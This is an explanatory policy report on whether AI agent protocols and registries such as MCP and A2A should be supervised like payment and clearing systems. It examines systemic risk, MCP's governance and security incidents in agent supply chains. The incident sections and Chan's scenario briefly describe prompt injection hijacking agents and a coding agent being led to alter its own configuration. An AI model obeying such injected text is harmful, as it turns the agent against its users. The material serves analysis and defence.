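# Should AI agent protocols and registries be supervised like systemically important payment and clearing systems?

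## AI agent protocols and registries, and how financial market infrastructure is supervised

AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as calling software tools or paying for goods, with limited human direction. To do useful work, they have to reach databases and websites, find other agents, show whom they act for, and pay. Agents from different makers can work together only if they share an agent interoperability layer. This layer consists of protocols (published rules for exchanging messages), code libraries that implement the protocols, registries (directories that agents or developers query to find tools, other agents or proof of identity) and identity services. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare such shared systems with TCP and HTTPS, the protocols that carry and encrypt web traffic, and expect them to become just as indispensable.

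Finance has had shared layers for much longer. Banks settle with each other through a few payment systems and traders through a few clearing houses. Public authorities supervise the firms that run these systems because a breakdown at one can hurt firms that had no part in causing it. Central banks are still considering whether the agent layer is becoming similar enough to need similar supervision. The Bank of England had maintained for years that the existing rules were enough, but in June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, told a conference in Portugal that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters.

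### One trip, step by step

When Google launched a protocol for agent payments in September 2025, its staff used the example of booking a trip (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A user gives an agent dates, a destination and a budget. The agent deals with airline and hotel agents and booking platforms, and books a flight and hotel once it finds a combination that fits the budget. Suppose the traveller lives in Manchester, wants three nights in Lisbon for under £700, and pays with a Visa card.

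The agent gets the traveller's calendar and current fares through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 and which is now the most widely used protocol of its kind among agents. The calendar company and the airline each run an MCP server, a program that lists the functions it offers and the inputs each one takes. The application that hosts the agent connects to the server, and the model chooses which function to call. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that without a common protocol, N models and M tools need up to N × M separate adapters, but with one, each model and tool needs only its own connection. They also warn that a standard description of a tool does not make the tool safe to call or show that the agent has permission to call it.

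To book the room, the agent has to find a hotel's own agent and hand over part of the job. A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol Google released in April 2025, covers both steps. An A2A agent can publish an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that describes its skills, how to reach it and what security it requires. By design, there is no central directory of these cards. Jones and Blount (2026) explain in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* that an organisation can look cards up in a public catalogue, keep an internal registry, or type in the addresses by hand. So whether an agent uses a registry at all depends on who built it.

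Once the traveller's agent has found the hotel's agent, it sends a request. The hotel's agent opens a task, gives it an identifier, and reports progress. It may pause to check whether a twin room is acceptable before it returns an offer. It keeps its internal tools and prompts hidden. This protects the hotel's business, but Xiong and colleagues point out that it also makes faults harder to trace and liability harder to assign.

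The hotel now wants to know that a real customer authorised the purchase. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is designed to show this with signed digital records called mandates. Before the agent starts, the traveller signs open mandates that limit what it can buy, how much it can spend and which card it can use. When the agent settles on a specific room and price, closed mandates tie its authority to that purchase. The merchant receives the checkout mandate, which refers to the items. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider (the service that holds the traveller's card details), the card network and the merchant's payment processor. These records are meant to provide an audit trail for disputes, but they don't by themselves determine who bears the loss. The rules are also still being developed. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that writes login standards, set up a working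 group on agent authentication only in April 2026, with AP2 and a Mastercard design among its starting material.

Signed limits matter here because language models can respond differently to the same instruction. In an International Monetary Fund note, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) contrast this with payment systems, which must apply fixed rules and reach a legally final result every time. They recommend using the model only for searching and choosing, and leaving authorisation and settlement to ordinary rule-bound software.

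The last step is the payment, which existing systems handle. Google Cloud describes AP2 as a "trust layer" on top of existing infrastructure, not a new payment system. The hotel's processor sends the charge through Visa's network to the traveller's bank, and the banks settle among themselves afterwards. Visa's European company already assesses itself against the international standards for market infrastructure, as the Bank of England requires (Visa, 2025).

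| Step | Written standard | Running service and its operator | If the service fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | MCP | Each tool's server, run by the airline, the calendar company or another owner | The agent loses one tool, or gets false data from it |
| Registry lookup | A2A's Agent Card format | A public catalogue or a company's own registry, if the agent uses one | Agents cannot find new partners, or reach an impostor |
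| Delegation | A2A | The hotel's agent, run by the hotel or its supplier | The booking stalls, or an error passes into later steps |
| Identity and authorisation | AP2, with login standards such as OAuth | The credential provider | Valid purchases stop, or forged authority passes as genuine |
| Payment | Card network rules | Visa, the banks and the settlement systems beneath them | Cards stop working at many merchants at once |

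### Standards, shared code and operated services

The table leaves out code libraries, which fail differently. Most developers import a package that someone else wrote instead of implementing a protocol from its text. Google's tutorial *Secure Agent Commerce with AP2 and UCP*, for example, walks developers through an agent that books cinema tickets from two mock theatres using ready-made packages for AP2 and for UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which sets the format of catalogues and checkouts. A bug in such a package is present in every product that includes it, and remains there until the product's maker updates to a corrected version.

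A written standard, by contrast, cannot crash, but it can contain a design mistake that every faithful implementation inherits. Fixing the mistake requires a new version, which implementers then have to adopt. An organisation usually maintains the text. For MCP and A2A, that is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation whose members now include Visa and Wells Fargo, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). AAIF could not halt the Lisbon booking, because maintaining a standard does not involve running the systems that follow it.

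A service that runs on an operator's machines can stop for all its users at once, and the operator can usually repair it for all of them at once. The operator is also a legal person whom an authority can inspect and give orders to. Financial oversight assumes that such a person exists. The Bundesbank's *Oversight of payment and securities settlement systems* places chief responsibility for safety on the operator or service provider, with the central bank checking its work. This makes it hard to compare AI agent infrastructure with payment and clearing systems, because the most widely shared parts of the agent layer are documents and code, and the parts that do have an operator are mostly small and numerous.

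### What payment systems, clearing houses and depositories do

Financial market infrastructure (FMI) means multilateral systems that clear, settle or record payments, securities or derivatives. A payment system moves money between banks. A central securities depository keeps the authoritative record of who owns which shares and bonds, and a securities settlement system transfers them by changing entries in the books. A central counterparty steps between the two sides of each trade and becomes "the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer", in the words of *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Clearing house is a looser term, which in the BIS glossary covers any multilateral arrangement that clears payments, securities or derivatives for its participants.

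Clearing means working out who owes what before money moves. Netting debts at this stage reduces the amount that has to be transferred, but it can also spread one bank's failure to others. Suppose bank A owes bank B £100 million, B owes bank C £90 million, and C owes A £80 million. Paying these debts separately would take £270 million of transfers. If they are netted, A pays £20 million, and B and C receive £10 million each. But if A fails before it pays and the system cancels all of A's transactions, as some older netting systems could, B loses the £100 million it was due and still owes C £90 million. Instead of collecting £10 million, B has to find £90 million by the end of the day. If B cannot pay, C is left short too.

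A central counterparty breaks this chain by honouring the failed member's trades itself. It pays for them with collateral and a clearing fund to which all members contribute in advance, so a large enough default still causes losses for the surviving members. Computer outages spread harm more simply, because a bank that does not receive the payments it expects may be unable to make its own. For these reasons, the Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems' *Central bank oversight of payment and settlement systems* (2005) set the standard that these systems should keep working when the markets around them are in crisis, and should never start a crisis themselves.

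Unlike a clearing house, an agent registry doesn't owe anyone money. If it goes down, a traveller may be left without a hotel room in Lisbon, but no other firm has to raise £90 million by evening. Harm from the agent layer would have to spread through interrupted service, false information or unauthorised actions. Swift is therefore a closer comparison than a clearing house. It carries payment messages between banks without holding their money, and central banks still oversee it.

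### Oversight, supervision and designation

Central bank oversight is fairly gentle. Under the definition that the ECB (European Central Bank) took over from the 2005 report, overseers monitor existing and planned systems, assess them for safety and efficiency, and induce change where necessary. Inducing change can mean little more than persuasion, and the Bundesbank writes that overseers in Germany have traditionally relied on "moral suasion".

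Supervision goes further than oversight, in that a bank supervisor inspects individual institutions in detail and has binding powers to intervene in them. In practice, oversight and supervision overlap. An ECB regulation binds systemically important payment systems. Some German infrastructures, including the central securities depository, also fall under prudential supervision, so overseers who fail to persuade one of these operators can turn to its supervisor.

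Designation is the formal decision that a named firm or system is important enough to come under special rules. In 2012 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of United States regulators, designated CLS Bank, which settles foreign exchange trades. CLS now publishes an account of how it meets the PFMI, the 24 international principles for market infrastructure, and updates it at least every two years. The criteria for designation vary by statute, but all of them can be applied only to a named party.

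### Four tests of systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure disrupts many firms or people who did not cause it and cannot easily avoid it. No single number measures it, but a registry and a clearing house, though different kinds of thing, can be compared using four tests, on size, interconnection, substitutability and common-mode failure.

Size is the amount of activity that would stop or go wrong if a system failed. For payment systems, the ECB's *Revised oversight framework for retail payment systems* uses financial impact and market penetration, among other factors. For agents, the popularity of a standard is a poor guide to how much would fail together. The A2A protocol is widely adopted. Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the apps on its HarmonyOS system, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft support it on their clouds, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's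 *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Yet an outage at Huawei would leave the three clouds running.

Interconnection concerns whether harm spreads beyond the direct users. If the hotel's agent wrongly confirms a room, the traveller's agent may then buy a non-refundable flight. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, expect errors to cascade in this way through chains of services that trust each other. Their paper surveys how such systems fit together, and it is better evidence that errors can spread this way than of how often they do.

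Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply users can switch when a provider fails. The traveller can still open the hotel's website, and a company whose registry is down can enter an Agent Card address by hand. Members of a central counterparty cannot switch as easily, because their open trades sit on its books. The agent layer seems easy to substitute today, but that depends on businesses keeping the older routes open and staffed.

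In a common-mode failure, many systems fail at once because they share a component or behave alike, without the failure having to spread from one to the next. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, imagines several businesses that manage their stock with the same company's agent. An attacker places a prompt injection (text that an agent reads and mistakes for instructions) on a supplier's website and hijacks all of their agents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) raises the same worry about banks that rely on the same cloud companies, model vendors or data suppliers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add that agents trained on overlapping data may settle on the same strategy without collusion and move markets faster than human herds do. They are wrong that correlated behaviour among humans is always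 intentional, as bank runs show, but their concern still holds. However, it is a concern about models, since two agents built on the same model could sell the same bond in the same second without sharing a protocol, and a supervisor of registries would not be in a position to prevent it.

### The question and the two main arguments

The question is whether any running service in the agent interoperability layer, or any widely copied piece of its code, scores badly enough on these tests that an authority should designate the legal person behind it and impose binding requirements. Written standards are relevant only through the bodies that maintain them.

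The main argument for supervising agent protocols and registries like payment and clearing systems is that companies have little incentive to spend money on reducing systemic risk. Customers choose an agent because it is useful and obeys them, and hardly anyone chooses one for its small contribution to systemic risk. Chan, who is otherwise sceptical of intervention, accepts that these incentives are weak, and notes that the United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council only after the 2008 crisis and standardised its stock market circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash. On this view, it is sensible to set requirements for a shared service before everybody depends on it.

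The main argument against such supervision is that there may be little to supervise yet, and that most of what exists is competently run. Chan expects private firms to build and secure most of this infrastructure because it makes their products more valuable, and thinks governments should monitor for now and hold off on significant further action. Davidovic and Tourpe describe agents' use in payments as early and limited. When agents do pay, they use systems that already have operators and overseers. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests using those systems as chokepoints for monitoring and controlling agents. That would catch the agent that overspends in Lisbon but miss one that deletes a hospital's records, because no payment takes place.

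## The Model Context Protocol: how many agents depend on it and who controls it

MCP is the most widely used agent protocol, so it is the best test of Chan's confidence in private firms. A supervisor would need to know how many agents could not quickly do without it, and who controls it.

### How a tool call works

The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. It asks the user for consent and decides which servers the agent may reach. For each server, the host creates a separate client, a component that talks only to that server. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers receive only the information they need and cannot read the whole conversation or see into each other. The host is responsible for enforcing these limits.

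Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon trip needs fares. Its host creates a client for the airline's server. The client can first ask which protocol versions and features the server supports, but may skip this. It then requests the server's list of tools, each described in ordinary language. The host merges this list with the calendar server's and gives the model the combined list. When the model picks the fare search, the client sends a tool call containing the tool's name and the chosen values, such as airports and dates, and the server sends back fares. If the server needs more information, such as the number of bags, it replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

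MCP clients connect directly to servers, with no central exchange like the Swift network between them. The request for fares goes straight to the airline's machine. Many servers run on the user's own computer. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes these local servers, which typically serve one client, from remote ones, which typically serve many. A local server's crash therefore usually affects only one person. But that person still relied on shared services to find and download the program, usually from npm or PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python packages.

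### What the official registry checks

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened an official registry in September 2025 as a "primary source of truth" about publicly available servers. The registry was still a preview in July 2026. An entry gives a server's name, a description, the package or web address where to find it, and instructions for starting it. The registry does not hold the server's code.

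The main check is that publishers control the names they use. To list a server under com.example, a publisher has to prove control of the domain example.com, and names that begin with io.github require control of the matching GitHub account. So a fraudster can't easily list a fake server under the airline's own domain. The publishing rules, which the directory company Glama mirrors in its *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), also cover ownership of the package that an entry points to and restrict which package stores it can come from.

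A registry listing is evidence of who published a server, but it is very weak evidence that the server is safe, and it doesn't show what the server does with a traveller's passport number. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry leaves security scanning to the package stores and to "downstream aggregators", the marketplaces and company catalogues that reuse its data. Its maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they don't remove servers merely for having security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

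Host applications are not supposed to query this registry directly. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* says marketplaces should instead copy the entries into their own databases about once an hour and serve users from there. The registry does not guarantee uptime or data durability. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Design Principles* treats 24 hours of downtime as acceptable because the registry's consumers keep copies, but no central bank would accept that much downtime from a large payment system.

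A working group of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project operates the hosted registry service and handles incidents, but the group is not a legal person. MCP is legally a series of LF Projects, LLC, a company through which the Linux Foundation houses projects, so an authority that wanted to designate the registry would probably have to start there.

### Stein's study of 177,000 tools

In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the number above 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Download counts don't measure what the agents do. The best evidence on that comes from Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

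Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, for projects described as MCP servers that had at least one star from a user. Stein added servers from Smithery, a registry then about ten times the size of the official one, and checked the collection against two popular lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. After Stein removed duplicates, projects without stars, and entries that a language model classified as not real servers, there were 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

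The same language model sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model on this classification 81% of the time.

Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Over the 16 months, the share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% to 65%, mainly because developers adopted general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Stein had download figures only for whole servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. Each download of a server with 30 action tools therefore counts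 as 30 uses, even if the user only calls two of them. Without weighting by downloads, action tools make up 36% of all tools.

The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, or about 8% of servers in the study. Stein noticed a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to reverse and less regulated. The broader category of business, finance and customer service accounts for 18% of tools but only 5% of server downloads, so developers seem to use far fewer of these tools than they have published.

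To estimate how much harm a tool could do, Stein matched it to an occupation and used a United States survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools belong to medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the exception, with far more action tools than its stakes would predict. Outside finance, Stein found servers for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents, but relatively few came from established companies. These servers tend to handle the less dangerous parts of a job. For example, medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions. The ratings are crude, since a tool that reads a bank balance and one that empties the account may both get the same job's rating.

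Stein also found that the share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude was involved in 69% of the AI-assisted servers. Shared coding agents are a plausible source of common-mode failure, though Stein did not test for this. If a coding agent habitually makes a particular mistake when it writes login code, thousands of unrelated companies may publish that mistake, and their servers could fail in the same way despite having no common operator.

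Stein's monitoring was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, so a central bank has already begun, in a small way, to do the monitoring that is an overseer's first task.

### What download counts miss

Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, which count installations rather than tool calls. A coding agent that installs the same server on a fresh virtual machine every day adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a connector that Anthropic has built into Claude can have a million users and add none. The counts also leave out remote servers, which need no download. This omission matters for systemic risk because remote servers are the ones whose outages affect many users at once. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

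Even a perfect count of tool calls would not show how much companies depend on MCP. Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, said in the July release announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. If its MCP server failed, the engineers behind those agents could presumably open Honeycomb's website and type the queries themselves. A company that made the same number of calls but no longer had staff who could do the work would be much worse off, and no public data set measures that difference for MCP.

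### A rough measure of exposure

A simple calculation shows which numbers would be worth collecting. Let *s* be the share of agents that rely on a layer at run time, meaning while they are working, and *h* the hours they need to switch to something else. Then

exposure = *s* × *h*

is the average working time lost per agent, counted across all agents, if the layer fails and stays down for at least *h* hours. If it comes back sooner, the length of the outage replaces *h*. Nobody has published values of *s* or *h* for any part of MCP, so the ones in this table are assumptions.

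| Layer | Share relying on it at run time | Hours to switch | Exposure per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 0% | Any | 0 |
| The official registry, if hosts queried it live | 40% | 10 | 4 hours |
| The official registry, if hosts use local copies | 1% | 10 | 6 minutes |
| One company's popular remote server | 5% | 72 | 3 hours 36 minutes |

The specification scores zero because agents don't access it while running. If the website that publishes it disappeared, all existing clients and servers could still communicate with each other.

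Local copies remove most of the exposure to a hosted registry going offline. In the third row, an outage affects only the 1% of agents that need an entry published after the last hourly copy, and the average loss falls from four hours to six minutes. An outage at the remote server does far more damage, although only one agent in 20 uses it, because its customers have accounts, permissions and years of data there and need three days to move. On these assumptions, a supervisor should look at the companies behind the largest remote servers well before the official registry. But the ranking depends heavily on switching time. If those customers could move in two hours instead of three days, the average loss would also be six minutes. A supervisor could measure switching time by asking large users to try it.

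The formula covers only outages, and it gives the same weight to an agent that orders stationery as to one that orders blood for a hospital. It also overstates the benefit of local copies, which shorten outages but can prolong errors. A false entry can spread to the marketplaces with the next hourly copy. When the registry's maintainers remove it, they normally change its status to "deleted" and leave the data accessible, so each marketplace then has to notice the change and act on it.

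A mistake in the specification would spread more slowly. The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake between client and server and the sessions that let a server keep track of a client across requests. Developers who relied on session identifiers have to rewrite part of their servers, but their existing systems did not all stop working on release day. A server that doesn't support a client's version replies with a list of those it does, and the client can retry with one they share. Starting with this release, features marked for removal must also stay for at least twelve months, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

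Changes to the SDKs reach developers faster than changes to the specification. The project updated its four main SDKs on the day of the release, and an error in one of them could reach any developer who installs new versions automatically. Whoever approves changes to the specification and the SDKs therefore has considerable influence over agents without operating any of them.

### Who decides what MCP says

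David Soria Parra, who co-invented MCP, and Den Delimarsky of Anthropic have the final say over the protocol as its lead maintainers. The project promoted Delimarsky to that role in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, the two leads can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who steer the specification. There are currently six core maintainers besides the leads. Below them, ordinary maintainers look after particular areas, such as an SDK or the documentation, and anyone can contribute.

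Lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol hold the role for life, and contributors cannot reach it through the project's contributor ladder. If a lead leaves, the remaining lead chooses the successor. One lead, co-inventor Justin Spahr-Summers, has already left. The core maintainers can declare a lead unable to serve, but they have no stated power to dismiss one for bad decisions.

Only the two leads can propose changes to these rules. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) conclude in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that any decision to make the project more accountable rests with those two people. That slightly overstates their control, since an amendment also needs approval from LF Projects and two-thirds of the core maintainers, which is six of the eight. But the leads are two of those eight and can replace the other six, so the vote is a weak check on them.

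The project reserves no seats for companies, and its members take part as individuals. But Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone in MCP's leadership works for one of eight companies. These companies are also the eight platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's charter caps the platinum tier at eight, so the tier has been full since the foundation launched in December 2025.

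Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The board controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects, while the committee oversees best practice and the foundation's technical vision. Gold members share one seat on the board and have none on the committee. Silver and associate members have no seats. Visa and Wells Fargo belong to the foundation but aren't platinum members, so they aren't entitled to a seat on the technical committee. Bloomberg is the only platinum member whose main business is serving the financial industry.

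During the foundation's first three years, any platinum member that contributed a project can also veto charter amendments, new rules, additional projects or a higher cap. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the three companies with this power.

The Agentic AI Foundation could have been set up differently, as other funds within the Linux Foundation were. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) houses Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run programs across large numbers of machines. The PyTorch Foundation houses PyTorch, a library that AI researchers use to build and train models. Bucknall and colleagues compared both charters with the Agentic AI Foundation's.

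| | Agentic AI Foundation (MCP) | CNCF (Kubernetes) | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
| Gold seats on the board | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver seats on the board | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Technical committee | One seat per platinum member | Board elects six, user companies two, project maintainers one; the committee adds two | One seat per platinum member, one per three gold members, one per project |
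| Leadership of the main project | Two leads for life | Seven people whom contributors elect for two years | A lead whom a supermajority of core maintainers can remove |

PyTorch is the closest comparison to MCP because it also gives a lead maintainer the final say, but it lets colleagues remove that person. The organisation that maintains the internet's core protocols goes further and lets its contributors recall their leaders. The CNCF has a separate advisory body for companies that use its software without selling it. The Agentic AI Foundation has no such body for users such as a bank that runs thousands of agents.

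### Does MCP need concentrated control?

MCP's growth is a decent argument for these arrangements. Without some authority over the protocol's text, large companies could each add their own extensions until a server written for Claude no longer worked with ChatGPT. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, see the foundation as a safeguard against such fragmentation because it provides a lasting process for managing versions and changes. The July release suggests that the leadership can make difficult decisions. It dropped sessions, which broke existing software, but many developers had asked for the change because it lets any machine in a server's fleet answer any request. A committee of forty companies might have taken longer to agree. Bucknall and colleagues criticise the structure but accept that a small group might also be better at pushing through security improvements, and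 they do not allege that anyone has abused the power.

Still, this defence doesn't explain why the leads should serve for life. PyTorch has a single lead and a coherent product, yet its lead can be dismissed. The argument also depends on growth eventually slowing, but only the three-year veto has an expiry date. MCP's rules offer some protection against conflicts of interest. Maintainers must put the project ahead of their employers, and a core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group must not share an employer with the parties. Bucknall and colleagues found no comparable policy in the foundation's charter, even though its top seats belong to companies that compete with each other and with many of the members below them.

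The other defence is that anyone unhappy with MCP's leadership can fork it, meaning copy the code and specification, change them and carry on independently, because both carry an open licence. But a fork is only useful if the program at the other end also supports it. If a fork wins over 10% of hosts and 10% of servers, and the two groups choose independently, only 1% of host and server pairs can use it. OpenAI's decision in March 2025 to adopt MCP, a direct competitor's protocol, instead of promoting one of its own shows how strong the incentive to use a shared protocol is.

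Network effects create weaker lock-in here than in, say, a telephone network, because a server can support two protocols at once. A server's developers could adopt a fork by adding a second library, without abandoning MCP. Getting the major hosts to support the fork would be harder, and the companies that own the most popular hosts are already platinum members of the foundation. Google or Microsoft could credibly threaten to leave, which probably does restrain Anthropic, but a bank or a small developer could not. The right to fork therefore protects the large platinum members from one another much more than it protects other MCP users from those members.

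Registry data is easier to replace. Anyone can copy the entries and set up a compatible registry. Because names are tied to web domains and GitHub accounts, a new operator could verify publishers again without the old operator's help, but it would still depend on GitHub and the domain name system.

A2A's move into the foundation in August 2026 put the leading protocols for using tools and for delegating work in the same organisation. No machines moved, so the exposure to an outage is unchanged, but influence over design is more concentrated. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the foundation's technical committee, a core maintainer co-chairs it, and another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board. A company that disliked MCP's direction might once have backed A2A as a rival, but would now find the same eight companies there. The move also has a benefit, because the foundation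 gives both protocols a common forum for shared problems, such as how to carry a traveller's permission from a tool call into a task for another agent. A public authority that wanted such a problem fixed would know whom to contact, although it could only request a fix.

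## Security failures in agent registries and shared code

Between June 2025 and April 2026, security companies found or disclosed four serious failures in the agent layer: a mail tool whose publisher turned it against its users, a marketplace with hundreds of malicious add-ons, a hosting company's exposed master credential, and a risky default in MCP's official libraries. They are good evidence of how far one failure can reach. But most of the numbers come from companies that sell protection against such failures, and their estimates of possible damage far exceed the confirmed damage.

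### The Postmark copy

Postmark is a service that companies use to send receipts, password resets and other automatic emails. It had put the code for its own MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on the npm package registry. According to Koi, a security company, an outside developer copied Postmark's code and released it on npm as "postmark-mcp". The first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to a server the developer controlled.

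ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, published its entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September, so public detection took about nine days.

Koi based its damage estimate on 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, treated each as a separate organisation, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. This gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The estimate is shaky, because ThaiCERT puts total downloads at about 1,643, and some of those were probably clean versions or automated installations. Anyone who sent mail with the malicious version had it stolen, but neither Koi nor Postmark named an affected organisation.

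The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them. This prevented new installations, but existing copies kept forwarding emails. Postmark could only disown the package and tell people to remove it, so each user's emails kept leaking until that user heard the news and acted on it. A name check like the one in the official MCP registry might have exposed the impostor, who did not control Postmark's domain, but it would not stop a publisher who owns a name and later turns malicious.

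### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that many people use as a personal assistant. Users can extend it with skills, which are packages that add abilities such as posting to social media. The main marketplace for skills is ClawHub. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the discovery of a large malware campaign there to 1 February 2026. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, had used an OpenClaw agent to help check all 2,857 skills on the marketplace. SC Media reported that Yomtov found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the total, and that 335 of them seemed to belong to the same campaign.

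Other counts are higher. Bitdefender, an antivirus company, found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes 1,184 packages to 12 accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. A total of 1,184 would be 41% of the marketplace Yomtov examined, so it probably includes later uploads or several versions of the same skill.

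ClawHub had let anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old publish skills. The attackers signed up in late January and researchers noticed them within a week or two, but by then people had installed their skills. Some contained Atomic macOS stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. VPNCentral reports that many of the malicious skills stayed online after the first removals, with thousands of downloads. Not every download means a victim, since researchers and automated scanners also download malware, but the harm is better documented here than in the Postmark case.

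A malicious skill is dangerous because it is not isolated from the agent that installs it. According to Unit 42, the skill gains the agent's full authority, including access to files, saved passwords and accounts where the user is already logged in. ClawHub's maintainers could remove listings and make publishing harder, but like npm, they could not remove malware from users' computers.

### Smithery's master credential

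Users of npm and ClawHub had to install something harmful before it could hurt them, but Smithery's customers could have been hurt without doing anything new. Smithery runs the registry from which Stein collected many servers, and it also hosts other people's MCP servers on machines it rents from Fly.io, a cloud company.

In June 2025 GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found that anyone who submitted a server to Smithery could read files on Smithery's build system from outside the submitted project. One of those files contained a credential for Fly.io. Smithery needed the credential only to store packaged software, but anyone who had it could also run commands on more than 3,000 hosted servers and parts of Smithery's own infrastructure.

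GitGuardian demonstrated the danger by recording one server's incoming traffic, in which it could read an API key, a password that one program uses to identify itself to another. An attacker could have used the same method to collect thousands of customers' keys to hundreds of services. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had done so.

GitGuardian discovered the flaw on 10 June and reported it to Smithery with a working demonstration on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential on 14 June and completed its fix on 15 June. GitGuardian published the story in October. It is unclear how long the flaw had existed before June.

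As the sole operator, Smithery could protect every customer at once. But if an attacker had already copied the keys, customers would have had to replace them at each service they had connected, even after Smithery was repaired, because many MCP servers use keys that stay valid until someone changes them. GitGuardian compares this with the 2025 attack on Salesloft, a sales software company, in which attackers used the access credentials that Salesloft stored for its customers to get into those customers' systems. This kind of attack can affect hundreds of companies at once.

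### How MCP's libraries launch local programs

A host application has to start any local MCP server it uses. MCP's SDKs do this by running an operating system command taken from a configuration file. They don't check that the command starts an MCP server, so a harmful command runs even if the connection then fails.

This is harmless if only the computer's owner can edit the configuration, but dangerous if an outsider can change it, for example through an unprotected web form or a prompt injection that causes a coding agent to alter its own settings. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability".

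flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post sympathetic to OX, attributes 73 million downloads to MCP's Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP are separate products that depend on the SDK, so installing either one can add two downloads to the combined total. OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet, while the figure of 200,000 is an estimate.

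OX demonstrated the flaws by running commands on six live commercial platforms and getting a harmless test entry into nine of the 11 MCP registries it tried. SecurityWeek reported that OX's disclosures had led to patches for more than ten serious vulnerabilities, though OX's table marks only three of its ten entries as patched. These demonstrations were all researchers' tests, and OX did not identify an outside attack that used the design.

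OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic replied that launching programs this way was an explicit part of how local servers work and "a secure default", and that developers of host applications are responsible for checking what goes into the configuration. LangChain, the maker of a popular library for building agents, gave a similar answer. Model Context Protocol's own *Security Policy* likewise warns that the local connection "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. Cantina, another security company, notes that the protocol's guidance also requires any host with one-click installation to show the user the exact command, mark it as dangerous and wait for approval.

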